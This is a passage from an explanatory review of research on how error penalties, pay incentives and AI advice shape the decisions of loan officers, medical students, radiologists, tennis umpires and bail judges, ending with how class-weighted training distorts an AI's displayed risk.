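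Limited liability should make a loan officer accept more risk, so giving her more to lose should make her approve fewer loans. Cole and colleagues gave some officers an extra 200 rupees at the start of a session, enough to cover the worst possible result. These officers' approval rate was 7.7 percentage points lower than under the baseline, while the rate for officers without the money was 4.8 points lower. Officers with the money also spent more on information, but neither difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

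The limit may have made a difference that the experiment could not measure precisely, or officers may not have worked out what they could lose. Officers without the extra money may also have seldom expected to hit the limit, but that seems less likely to be the full explanation. At the average approval rates in the high-powered sessions, about one session in four would have ended with a negative bonus if decisions on the six files were independent. Losing 200 rupees is also much less serious than losing a job, which may be the larger penalty for a real reviewer.

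### Volume pay at an American bank

*Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013) examines a pay change at a large US commercial bank, where the loans and losses were real. In 2005, the bank moved about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division from a fixed salary to pay based on the volume of loans they made. The study uses more than 30,000 applications handled by over 130 officers to compare how lending changed between 2004 and 2005 for these officers and for colleagues who stayed on a salary.

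The new pay rewarded an approval whether or not the borrower later defaulted, much like the origination bonus in India. It had these effects:

| Outcome | Change under volume pay |
|---|---|
| Rate of loan approval | Up 31% |
| Size of approved loans | Up 15% |
| Chance of default within 12 months | Up 1.2 percentage points (28%) |
| Time taken to decide | Down by half |

The officers could also respond by lending more to each borrower, which a simple approve-or-reject experiment can't measure. Agarwal and Ben-David found that loans that would not have been made under fixed salaries accounted for about 40% of the rise in defaults. Including excessively large loans made by officers on volume pay raised the explained share to about 66%. A penalty for false approvals could therefore lead a reviewer to approve the same applicants for smaller amounts, which a count of approvals would not show.

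The loans were rated safer but performed worse. The officers' internal risk scores improved by about 30% of a standard deviation, and the scores carried twice as much weight in approval decisions as before. External credit ratings also improved, by about 10% of a standard deviation, so the officers may have attracted or chosen some applicants with better records. But the officers' own assessments did not help predict defaults. Together with the higher default rate, this is better evidence of distorted risk assessment than the scores from the Indian experiment. An AI trained on such scores could reproduce the distortion.

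Officers on volume pay were more likely to approve loans in the second half of the month, when an extra loan added more to their bonus. Salaried officers showed no comparable pattern. The bank had assigned officers according to which of its old human resources computer systems they belonged to, rather than at random. Still, the groups had similar applications and made similar decisions before the change, which makes it plausible that the pay caused the difference. The timing supports this explanation, because a rise that follows the bonus schedule is hard to explain in another way.

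The additional lending did not make the loans unprofitable on average, but those with a high predicted chance of default lost money under reasonable assumptions about how much the bank could recover. Their interest rates were too close to those on safer loans to cover the extra risk. Volume pay gave loan officers no reason to care about these losses, so the bank needed a contract that did.

### Medical students with an AI adviser

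No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned reviewers to different ratios of error penalties and also randomly varied whether they got AI advice. The closest is *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (Wang, Wei and Xue, 2024), which randomly assigned 120 medical students in China to one of three pay schemes. Every student answered each question first alone and then again with advice from ChatGPT.

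The students read 20 short case descriptions from a question bank for the national medical licensing exam. They had to choose a medicine from five options. Only one was right, and the students knew this, but they could prescribe two. The researchers called any answer with two medicines overuse. Each answer also determined a donation to a charity for children with leukaemia and cancer, which stood in for the patient's welfare. The payoffs in yuan were:

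| Prescription | Flat pay | Progressive pay | Regressive pay | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right medicine only | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| The right medicine and a wrong one | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| One wrong medicine | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Two wrong medicines | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A student who has chosen one medicine and is deciding whether to add another faces a choice similar to an approval decision. Adding a wrong medicine is a false approval, and leaving out the right one is a false rejection. Under regressive pay, a false approval costs her 1.5 yuan and a false rejection costs 3, a ratio of 0.5, so she should add the medicine unless the chance that it is wrong exceeds two thirds. Under progressive pay, she earns 2 yuan more for any second medicine, so a student who cared only about money would always add one. Flat pay gives her no financial reason to add the medicine or leave it out.

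The pay schemes change the incentive to approve, but they don't provide a comparison of two cost ratios, because a student on flat or progressive pay earns the same whether her medicines are right or wrong.

The figures below show the students' answers before and after they saw the AI's advice. The figures for missed and wrong medicines are calculated from the rates of overuse and accuracy that the paper reports.

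| Per 100 questions | Flat | Progressive | Regressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two medicines prescribed, before AI | 24 | 58 | 26 |
| Two medicines prescribed, after AI | 16 | 43 | 10 |
| Right medicine missed, before AI | 44 | 33 | 34 |
| Right medicine missed, after AI | 23 | 18 | 23 |
| Wrong medicines prescribed, before AI | 68 | 91 | 60 |
| Wrong medicines prescribed, after AI | 39 | 60 | 32 |

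Progressive pay more than doubled the share of answers with two medicines. Before seeing any advice, students still gave up the extra 2 yuan on 42% of questions. They may have cared about the donation or disliked giving an answer they knew was partly wrong. Like the loan officers on the origination bonus, they responded strongly to the money but did not always choose the option that paid them most.

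Wang and colleagues emphasise that the AI reduced overuse by 62% under regressive pay, compared with 34% under flat pay and 26% under progressive pay, which they call a synergy between AI and incentives. The size of this synergy depends on the measure. In percentage points, overuse fell almost equally under regressive pay (16) and progressive pay (15). The gap in overuse between these two schemes was 32 points before the advice and 33 after it, so the AI did not make the students less responsive to being paid for a second medicine. Overuse fell by 1.6 more questions out of 20 under regressive pay than under flat pay, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

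The AI had a clearer effect on how pay influenced accuracy. Before the advice, students on flat pay included the right medicine in their answers 56% of the time, and those on regressive pay 66%. With the advice, these rose to 77% and 78%. Most of the improvement came from the AI's answers, which were available to everyone, so it mattered less how hard the pay scheme had made students think. When the advice conflicted with a student's first answer, the second answer included the AI's choice about 90% of the time, though it could also include the student's own. The AI was right on about 74% of the questions in the whole bank. If it did equally well on those in the experiment, a student on regressive pay who copied it every time would have earned about 4.8 yuan per question, almost exactly the average for students on that scheme.

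The word "overuse" is misleading for some of these answers. Suppose a student on regressive pay has narrowed the choice to two medicines that she thinks are equally likely to be right. Her expected pay is 3.75 yuan if she prescribes one and 4.5 yuan if she prescribes both. Prescribing both also increases the expected donation. Wang and colleagues estimate that non-monetary motives explain about 43% of overuse, because roughly that share remains without progressive pay. But under regressive pay, some of the remaining overuse increases the student's expected pay.

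The AI's advice should reduce these hedged answers without changing the threshold at which students add a medicine. If the advice leaves a student 80% sure of one medicine, any other has at most a 20% chance of being right, which is below the one-third chance that would justify adding it. Better information could therefore explain the fall in overuse under regressive pay, even if students' attitude to errors stayed the same.

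The experiment can't separate the effect of the AI's advice from the effect of a second look, because everyone saw the advice after answering alone and no group revised its answers without it. A student with more time to think might drop a doubtful medicine even without advice. With only 40 students per scheme, the study could also have missed a moderate change in how they responded to pay.

### Radiologists' probabilities and decisions

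Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked radiologists for probabilities as well as recommendations, which makes it possible to separate a high estimate of risk from a strict threshold. (This is Nikhil Agarwal, while the study of volume pay is by Sumit Agarwal.)

The researchers recruited 180 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's probabilities for a range of diseases, or with both. Some assessed each case under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so they would forget their earlier answers. The AI was trained on more than 220,000 X-rays but had no access to clinical histories.

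For each disease, the radiologist used a slider to rate how likely it was, then decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. If a case with the disease counts as bad, not recommending follow-up is an approval. Missing a disease is then a false approval, and recommending unnecessary follow-up is a false rejection.

With both answers, researchers can estimate how a radiologist weighs the two errors. Suppose she recommends follow-up whenever she puts the chance of disease at 15% or more, but never when she puts it at 5% or less. Her threshold lies between those values, so she must consider a missed disease about 6 to 19 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up. More cases with probabilities between 5% and 15% would narrow the range.

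On average, the radiologists put the chance of disease at 23% and recommended follow-up 32% of the time. One would expect this if they considered a missed disease the worse error, but the averages don't prove it. Radiologists who recommended follow-up only when they put the chance of disease above 50% could produce the same averages if their estimates varied enough.

The experiment didn't try to change how serious the radiologists considered each type of error. Some participants could earn a $120 bonus for accurate probabilities. As in most of the online experiments, this incentive penalised errors in general. The scoring rule penalised an estimate 20 points too high as much as one 20 points too low, so it gave participants no reason to favour either error. The bonus had no significant effect on performance.

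The AI was more accurate than about two thirds of the radiologists, and they moved their estimates towards its predictions, but their average accuracy didn't improve. The AI improved their estimates when it was confident and worsened them when its probabilities were in the middle of the range. By contrast, clinical histories reduced the average error in radiologists' probabilities by about 5%.

To find out why the AI didn't help more, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's estimate with what Bayes' rule would give. In the model that fitted best, radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about 30% of its proper weight on the log-odds scale, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds of disease by 4 multiplied them by about 1.5. The radiologists also behaved as if the AI's evidence were independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray.

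Agarwal and colleagues prove that a reviewer whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight can't make worse decisions with it than without it, because whenever the advice changes her decision, the change is correct. Counting the same evidence twice, however, can make her decisions worse.

A loan reviewer who gives the AI too little weight could appear to fear false approvals. The earlier reviewer, who puts the chance of default at 60% before the AI recommends approval, should lower her estimate to 27%. If she gave the advice as little weight as the radiologists did, she would lower it only to about 50%, and with a threshold of 40% she would reject the loan. A researcher who assumed that she had updated correctly would conclude that her threshold was below 27%, and might wrongly attribute the rejection to a penalty for defaults. Underweighting would also make her accept too few "reject"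 recommendations on applicants she initially considered safe, whereas a strict threshold would not.

The researchers counted a disease as present if the average probability from five specialists was above 50%, and a radiologist's recommendation as correct if it matched that classification. By this measure, radiologists were right about 70% of the time. Like other accuracy measures, it ignores the relative severity of the two types of error, so it can't be used to judge whether radiologists took the right risks.

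### When a risk score changes the threshold

AI advice could also change how much risk a reviewer will accept, even if the penalties for her errors stay the same. Green and Chen (2021) tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* with 2,140 members of the public, who made simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial and granting government loans, with or without an algorithm's risk assessment.

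In the loan decisions, the risk assessment made participants more risk-averse, which reduced the amount of government aid by 8.3%. In the bail decisions, it made them more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, so they distinguished more sharply between defendants they considered risky and those they considered safe. Green and Chen estimate that this increased the racial disparity in pretrial detention by 1.9%. The disparity can grow even if the assessment doesn't change how people treat race directly, because responding more strongly to risk widens the gap in detention rates between any two groups whose average perceived risk differs.

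A risk score may draw a reviewer's attention to the error it measures. Scores for default risk omit how a loan would help an applicant who repays it, and scores for reoffending risk omit how detention would harm the defendant. The reviewer might then act as if false approvals had become more harmful. Benk and Miller's participants also changed their criterion when they saw recommendations, although their task involved words and had no bearing on public safety.

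To separate this effect from that of a penalty, an experimenter has to test all four combinations of penalty and advice, with each either present or absent. The experimenter also has to ask reviewers for their probability estimates, as Agarwal and colleagues did, because a score usually changes those estimates too.

### Loan decisions with equal payoffs

The loan task in Nizri and colleagues' *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* gave participants AI forecasts and set the same payoff for both errors, so they should have rejected loans with a default risk above 50%. In real lending, the two errors rarely lead to equal losses. Under Cole and colleagues' high-powered contract, a loan officer should reject above 33%, and with the costs in the German credit data, above 17%. Approving a loan with a 30% default risk was therefore correct in the experiment but would be wrong at a bank with the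 German costs.

A bank therefore can't tell from this task alone whether forecasts that people follow more closely would lead to better lending. The most effective version moved the displayed probabilities towards 0 and 100% to offset how people misread them. Suppose the screen shows a true risk of 20% as 12%. A participant who misreads 12% as 20%, as the adjustment assumes, makes the right decision with either equal payoffs or the German costs. A participant who takes 12% literally is still right with equal payoffs, because both values are far below 50%, but with the German costs she approves a loan she should reject. So the adjustment has to fit the individual reviewer much better when the threshold is low, and an experiment with equal payoffs can't show whether it does.

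## Evidence from courts, sport, lending and liability outside the laboratory

In an experiment on pay, the researcher sets the penalty for each mistake. Outside the laboratory, the penalty may be an angry crowd, a lost election or a lawsuit, and researchers have to infer its size from people's decisions. This is easier when they know which decisions were wrong. Few workplaces record that, but professional tennis does, because cameras track where every ball lands.

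### Tennis umpires under review

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied what happened when tennis tournaments began letting players challenge line calls in 2006. After a challenge, a stadium screen shows where the ball landed according to Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm. If the umpires' call was wrong, the whole crowd sees the correction.

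The umpires make their call before they know what Hawk-Eye will show, so it does not advise them. Review can still change their calls by changing what happens to umpires after a mistake. Calling a ball in is like approving a case, because play continues. A false approval is an "in" call on a ball that landed out, and a false rejection is an "out" call on a ball that landed in.

A mistaken "out" call is more awkward to correct than a mistaken "in" call. When review reverses a mistaken "in" call, the challenger usually gets the point. A mistaken "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players may argue. Umpires who want to avoid this can be expected to call more close balls in.

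Almog and colleagues compared 109 men's tennis matches played without review and 589 played with it. After adjusting for differences between the matches, umpires called 42.8% of balls landing within 20 mm of the line "in" without review and 49.0% with it. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, for balls just outside the line. It fell by 4.1 points for balls up to 20 mm inside the line and by 7.7 points for those 20 to 40 mm inside.

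The unadjusted figures for all balls within 100 mm of the line are:

| Per 100 calls | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken "in" calls (false approvals) | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Mistaken "out" calls (false rejections) | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| All mistakes by umpires | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| Mistakes left after review | 13.9 | 9.0 |

Knowing that a machine would catch their errors therefore didn't make umpires careless. But the evidence that they became more accurate is weak. With controls, mistakes fell by 1.1 points, which is not statistically significant. On the hardest serves, those landing within 20 mm of the line, umpires made about 23% more mistakes than before.

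The change in the mix of errors is better supported, but it isn't certain either. The difference between the rise in errors outside the line and the average fall inside it is 14.5 points (p = 0.034). When Almog and colleagues compare only events observed both with and without review, the difference shrinks to 10.2 points and is no longer significant. Nearly all the matches without review came earlier, so something else could have changed in the meantime. A senior tennis official told the researchers that the training, assessment and pool of umpires had stayed much the same, and that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

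### What being overruled costs an umpire

The paper first circulated as *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*. Its revised version doesn't quantify umpires' private penalty for being overruled, but the published rates allow a rough estimate of how review changed the relative penalties for the two errors. The estimate assumes that umpires' impressions of where a ball landed are right on average, and that close balls land in about as often as out. In the standard normal model, the share of balls on the line that umpires call in then equals their approval threshold. A threshold of 49.0% implies that the penalty for a mistaken "out" call is 1.04 times the penalty for a mistaken "in" call. A threshold of 42.8% implies a ratio of 57.2/42.8, or 1.34. Under these assumptions, review raised the relative penalty for a mistaken "out" call by about 28%.

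The calculation attributes the whole shift to umpires' dislike of being overruled, but there are at least two other explanations. One is learning. Almog and colleagues point to research on how people see moving objects, which may explain why umpires called more than half of the closest balls out before review. If umpires learned from Hawk-Eye that they were doing this, they would have corrected it even if they didn't mind being overruled. The share of "in" calls moved towards one half, as one would expect from learning.

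The other is that players' challenges corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls but only 22% of mistaken "out" calls. An umpire who cared about a fair result might worry less about the mistake that review was more likely to fix, and so call more balls in. An umpire who simply hated being overruled would have called more balls out. For embarrassment alone to explain the shift, having an "out" call reversed would have to feel more than one and a half times as bad as having an "in" call reversed.

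Umpires' later calls in the same match give some support to the idea that public correction matters. After a reversed "out" call they called more close balls in, and after a reversed "in" call they called fewer in. The shift after a reversed "out" call was 11.5 points larger than after an "out" call that the cameras upheld, so being challenged does not by itself explain the reaction. But umpires also learn from a reversal that they misjudged a ball, and players choose which calls to challenge, so these results can't separate the effect of embarrassment from that of learning.

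An organisation that introduces this kind of review has to consider how its staff will respond. Almog and colleagues' figures imply that the umpires' response made review less valuable if an uncorrected false approval does more than about four times as much harm as an uncorrected false rejection, and more valuable below that ratio. This assumes that corrected mistakes do no harm. They also cite two 2026 studies of baseball's new challenge system for balls and strikes, one of which found that umpires' thresholds shift within a game when the pressure from challenges is lopsided.

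### Lenient advice for bail judges

Unlike umpires, bail judges hear the algorithm's recommendation before they decide. This makes it hard to tell whether a judge follows the recommendation because it is informative or because following it is safer for her. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a setting in Kentucky where the recommendation arrived later than the information it was based on.

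Kentucky had assessed defendants' risk with algorithms since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In the period Albright studied, the algorithm added up points for things like pending cases and missed court dates. A court officer could then tell the judge by phone whether the total counted as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation that judges not require money for release if the risk was low or moderate. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring stayed the same.

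Releasing a defendant without money bail corresponds to an approval, and it is a false approval if she then commits a crime or fails to appear in court. Judges could already hear the risk level, so the recommendation should have changed nothing if it affected them only by giving them information. If it reduced the blame they faced for a release that went wrong, they should have released more low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail.

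Albright analysed about 131,000 cases. She first compared the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk ones, and found that the law increased release without money bail by about 50%. She then compared defendants just below and just above the high-risk cutoff, who had nearly the same scores but were treated differently under the law, and found an increase of around 40%.

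The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some may have been hearing it for the first time. To measure this, Albright used the cutoff between low and moderate risk. The recommendation is the same on both sides of that cutoff, so a jump in decisions there shows that judges are using the risk level. Comparing the periods before and after the law, she estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she attributes an increase of 30 to 40% near the high-risk cutoff to the recommendation itself.

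She also looked at defendants charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge learns almost nothing from hearing that such a defendant is low-risk, yet release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them.

This is good evidence that the recommendation changed decisions without changing what judges knew, but much weaker evidence that judges felt protected from blame. Albright's test distinguishes a change in judges' information from a change in their incentives, and several things besides blame could have changed their incentives. A judge who overrode the recommendation had to give a reason, although "flight risk" was enough. The recommendation also came from the state legislature, so judges may have taken it as a statement of how the public weighs the two errors, or felt they should follow the law.

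The paper's evidence about blame itself is anecdotal. Judges in New York said in court that they had released people only because the law forced them to. A district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal, partly because a man who went on to commit a lethal crime had been released on bail too low for his risk assessment. Albright wrote in the 2025 version that recommendations may reduce judges' liability, but in a later abstract she says only that they may change "the cost of certain decisions", which is closer to what she tested.

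Lenient recommendations may also reduce incarceration less than these percentages suggest. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, which used risk assessments to keep low-risk offenders out of jail or prison, had little or no effect on incarceration rates. This is compatible with Albright's finding because Albright measured the first bail decision, and some defendants who would have had to pay for release could have afforded it. The brief also found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations, so the average effect is a poor guide to how any one judge responded.

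### Judges before an election

One way to test whether fear of blame affects judges' decisions is to compare the same judges under more and less public scrutiny. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, published in *AEA Papers and Proceedings*, did this with judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Learning about the algorithm can't easily explain this timing, because the judges would not have forgotten what they had learned once the election was over.

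Voters might punish a judge whenever a defendant she released commits a crime, which would increase the penalty for all false approvals. They might instead punish her mainly when an algorithm had warned against the release, which would be an override penalty. Either form of career penalty could lead judges to agree more often with "detain" recommendations. To tell the two apart, one would also need to know whether judges became stricter with defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing.

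Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detentions had little visible benefit, though a short period before an election may include too few cases to detect a small benefit.

### A randomised test of a risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the hearings in which a judge would see a risk assessment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from 1,891 cases. The assessment scores a defendant's risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a violent one, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge either requires cash bail or releases the defendant on a signature, which counts as approval here.

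These are the shares of defendants who had to post cash bail, calculated from the published counts:

| | Judge didn't see the assessment | Judge saw the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Assessment recommended a signature | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Assessment recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |

The judge's overall strictness hardly changed. Decisions moved towards the recommendation in both directions, and agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points. If seeing risk scores had mainly made the judge more afraid of false approvals, as Green and Chen's laboratory results on loans might suggest, cash bail should have become more common in both groups. The pattern could mean that the judge learned something from the assessment or felt some pressure to agree with it. Any such pressure was mild, because the judge still went against the recommendation in about a quarter of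 cases.

The assessment didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions. This is hard to establish because nobody knows how a defendant who had to post bail would have behaved if released on a signature. But defendants were randomly assigned to be judged with or without the assessment, so both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released. If the judge releases 10 more of these people per 1,000 in one group, she must have made 10 fewer false rejections per 1,000 there. False approvals can be counted directly as releases that went wrong. The researchers can therefore calculate how much each type of error differs between the groups and give the two types any relative weight.

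### When the judge is better than the score alone

Comparing the judge with the assessment alone takes more steps, because no hearing left the decision to the assessment. Where the two agree, they make the same mistakes, so only their disagreements matter. Among the 943 cases in which the judge didn't see the assessment, there were two kinds:

- In 195 cases, the judge accepted a signature and the assessment recommended cash bail. These defendants' behaviour after release is known.
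- In 89 cases, the judge required cash bail and the assessment recommended a signature. Nobody knows how these defendants would have behaved on a signature.

Suppose, as an invented figure, that 39 of the 195 went on to offend. Following the assessment would have avoided those 39 false approvals but added 156 false rejections. For the other 89, one can only work out the two extremes:

| If, of the 89 defendants, | Change in false approvals | Change in false rejections | The judge is better |
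|---|---|---|---|
| none would have offended | 39 fewer | 67 more | if the cost ratio is below 1.7 |
| all would have offended | 50 more | 156 more | at any cost ratio |

The 67 in the first row is the 156 extra false rejections minus the 89 that the assessment would have avoided. Dividing 67 by 39 gives the ratio of 1.7. The judge's decisions are preferable at any ratio below 1.7, whatever the 89 would have done, but above it these counts aren't enough to determine which decisions are better. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive the tightest limits that the design allows, without assuming anything about how the unobserved defendants would have behaved.

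In their data, the assessment alone made significantly more mistakes than the judge about missed court dates and violent crime, whether or not the judge had seen it. That comparison gives false approvals and false rejections equal weight. The assessment was harsher than the judge and tended to make more false rejections, so the judge would also do better if false rejections were given more weight. As false approvals are given more relative weight, her advantage may shrink or disappear.

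The cost ratio in this method reflects how whoever is choosing between the judge and the assessment weighs the two errors. A county that considers a violent crime 20 times as bad as a needless demand for bail can use that ratio to decide which system it prefers. The ratio doesn't show how the judge weighs the errors, or what she would suffer if a defendant she released made the news.

### Loan officers who overrule an AI

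Lenders can use pay to directly change the penalties reviewers face for errors. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI recommends approval or rejection, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. A randomly assigned loan officer then interviews the applicant online, usually for about 30 minutes, and makes the final decision.

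The AI had recommended rejecting 60.9% of the 18,490 loans that the officers approved in the study. The company told the researchers that officers rarely turned down applicants whom the AI had approved. Reviewers who mainly feared blame for defaults would override "approve" more than "reject", so some other motive must have been stronger here.

Pay is one possible explanation. The officers received a fixed salary and a bonus, and until July 2024 the company had no formal policy of counting loan quality in their evaluations. The number of approvals was a key target for the department, and a large screen in the meeting room showed everyone's progress in real time. The officers may also have had information the AI lacked. For example, they noted that one borrower's daughters were willing to support the business.

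The officers' overrides and other changes seem to have raised average profit slightly. Chen and colleagues estimate a profit of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with 12,109 if the company had followed the AI, although the changes reduced profit on about 43% of loans. The estimate depends on strong assumptions, including that the company would have lent the money from any loan the AI rejected to somebody else at the average interest rate, with the same repayment record. Most of the variation in the officers' contribution came from the size of the loans, and officers lent more than the AI recommended. Lending more tends to be profitable when almost everyone repays, and so few borrowers failed to repay their principal that the researchers couldn't study such losses. The larger loans could lose the company money in a year with more defaults.

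On 1 July 2024, the company began evaluating officers equally on the number of loans they approved and the default rate on loans they had approved in the previous 12 months. This raised the penalty for a false approval. Theory predicts that officers would then accept less default risk, and so override "reject" less often. The study can't test this prediction properly, because privacy law prevents the company from keeping rejected applications, and without them approval rates can't be compared.

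Chen and colleagues examined which factors were associated with better or worse changes to the AI's recommendations. After July, officers' contribution to profit rose more when their notes discussed the borrower's business prospects or family support. Sharing a home province with the borrower had been associated with less profitable decisions, but this association weakened after July. These results suggest that officers used their private knowledge more carefully when defaults counted against them.

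Other results were less encouraging. Officers contributed less to profit when the borrower also had loans elsewhere, and when officers asked for documents that the AI had already processed. Both associations became stronger after July. Chen and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and conclude that the new policy made officers rely less on the AI. But a careful officer would also ask for a bank statement again if a default now costs her more, much as Wiczorek and Meyer's participants re-checked more often when the situation seemed riskier. The extra checking may have wasted time without reflecting distrust of the AI.

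The comparison also has no control group, because all the officers moved to the new policy on the same day. At about the same time, the company separated the loan approval department from the one that recruits borrowers. The officers had by then worked with the AI for longer. The reorganization or the added experience could also have altered their decisions.

The new policy might even have made officers more cautious than the company would want. The company counts a loan as in default once a payment is more than 10 days late, but it generally recovers at least the principal. An officer could therefore lose part of her bonus over a borrower who paid late but cost the company very little.

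### How a lawsuit could penalise overriding

Doctors risk being sued for their errors, a penalty their employers don't set. If a radiologist dismisses a shadow that the AI has flagged on a scan and the patient turns out to have cancer, the flag will be part of the evidence against her in a lawsuit. Albright quotes a school therapist in a similar position, who found it hard to imagine letting someone go after an algorithm had rated that person high-risk.

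Verdicts would create an override penalty if jurors blamed a radiologist more for missing a cancer that the AI had flagged than for missing the same cancer when the AI had not flagged it. To illustrate how this would affect her decisions, suppose that a needless follow-up is a loss of 1 for her, every missed cancer leads to a lawsuit, and losing the lawsuit is a loss of 20. As in the radiology experiment described earlier, sending a patient home without follow-up is an approval.

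| What the AI reported | Chance that she loses | Expected cost of a missed cancer | Approval threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 50% | 10 | 9% |
| AI flagged the cancer | 75% | 15 | 6% |
| AI found nothing | 40% | 8 | 11% |

If a radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 8% after considering everything, including the AI's output, she orders a follow-up when the AI has flagged the scan and sends the patient home when it has not. In the last row, she can say that the AI missed the cancer too, which is the same protection that Albright suspects bail judges get from lenient advice.

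The added legal risk of overriding the AI comes almost entirely from dismissing its flags, because patients seldom sue over an unnecessary follow-up ordered against its advice. McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts that a clinician facing this risk would follow too many of the AI's flags, including some that she has good reason to think are false.

Mock jurors can supply the figures in the second column. An experimenter gives everyone the same missed cancer, randomly varies what the AI reported, and asks whether the radiologist should be liable. This measures how outsiders assign blame. For liability to affect their decisions, radiologists must also expect these verdicts and act on them, but malpractice insurance may pay most of the damages. Their reputation and the strain of a trial could still matter to them, but verdicts don't measure either.

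What jurors learn about the AI should also affect their verdict. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 scans, of which 100 show cancer. A radiologist dismisses 600 of the flags and is wrong about 6. She is right about the other 594, or 99%, and spares those patients a needless follow-up. The jury hears about one of the 6 errors but not from the patients she spared. Unless someone explains that nine in ten flags are false alarms, jurors may take the flag as proof that she should have known.

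## Putting the cost of errors into the AI or into the reviewer's pay

An AI whose flags are mostly false alarms may be working as its developers intended. If a missed cancer is much worse than a needless follow-up, they have reason to make the AI flag scans even when cancer is unlikely. Similarly, a bank that fears defaults can train its AI to lean towards "reject", penalise its reviewers for false approvals, or do both.

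### Counting the same cost twice

Developers often create such a lean by weighting the training data. A mistake about a loan that defaulted might count four times as much as a mistake about one that the borrower repaid. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, work out how this changes the AI's output. If an applicant's true risk of default is q and defaults have a weight of w, a well-trained AI will output

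w × q / (w × q + 1 − q).

The weighting therefore multiplies the odds of default by w.

Suppose the bank's cost ratio is 4, so it wants to reject applicants whose risk is above 20%. It gives defaults a weight of 4 in training, and it also charges the reviewer 4 for a false approval and 1 for a false rejection. Nobody tells her about the weighting, so she takes the number on her screen to be the risk of default:

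| True risk | Risk on the screen | Best decision for the bank | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | Approve | Approve |
| 10% | 31% | Approve | Reject |
| 15% | 41% | Approve | Reject |
| 30% | 63% | Reject | Reject |

The reviewer rejects everyone with a true risk above about 6%, which would be right if a default cost 16 times as much as a lost customer. It costs only 4 times as much, but the bank has counted that factor twice, once in the AI and once in her pay, and the two multiply. If 1,000 applicants each have a 10% risk and each lost customer costs the bank 1 unit, rejecting them all saves 400 units in defaults but costs 900 in lost customers.

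Either method would have worked by itself. These are the true risks above which she would reject:

| | AI shows the true risk | AI gives defaults a weight of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both errors cost her the same | 50% | 20% |
| A false approval costs her 4 times as much | 20% | 6% |

The two 20% entries are equivalent only if she gives the AI's output its full weight. If she underweighted it as much as the radiologists described earlier did, with equal penalties she would approve applicants with a risk of up to 40%. A penalty in her pay doesn't depend on how much weight she gives the AI's output.

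The same mistake can happen when the screen shows only a recommendation. The weighted AI recommends approval only if the true risk is below 20%. A reviewer who assumes the cutoff is 50% will treat an "approve" recommendation as weaker evidence of low risk than it is, and will override some that already meet her own threshold. The students in Douer and Meyer's study made a similar error when they rejected items cleared by a classifier set for a much higher cost ratio than their own.

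A bank may not know that its AI overstates the risk of default. Developers also weight the training data when one outcome is rare, to give that outcome more influence on the AI. If 5% of loans default, giving defaults and repayments equal influence means counting each default 19 times. The AI then displays a 5% risk as 50%, and a reviewer with a threshold of 20% rejects everyone whose true risk is above 1.3%. If the developer discloses the weight, the bank can divide the displayed odds by it to get the true odds. Otherwise, the bank can check how many past applicants with a displayed risk of 50% defaulted.

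### Weighting before or after training

Even if nobody counts a cost twice, weighting the training data might make the AI less accurate. Autor and colleagues argue this in National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 34504, which has not been peer reviewed. They compare two ways of building the same cost ratio into an AI. Developers can weight the errors during training, or they can train the AI with equal weights and then apply the formula above to its output.

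They tested both methods on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with a single disease or with no finding, and on CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs in 10 or 100 categories. In most tests, one category had 99 times the weight of any other. For the X-rays, this was one of four diseases. For the photographs, it was the hardest category for the AI, which was cats in the 10-category set and maple trees in the 100-category set. Another X-ray test used weights that compensated for how rare each disease was. The researchers trained each version five times.

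They measured how far the AI's probabilities were from the truth (the weighted loss, where lower is better) and how valuable its decisions were at the chosen weights:

| Category with extra weight | Loss, weighted in training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in the value of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
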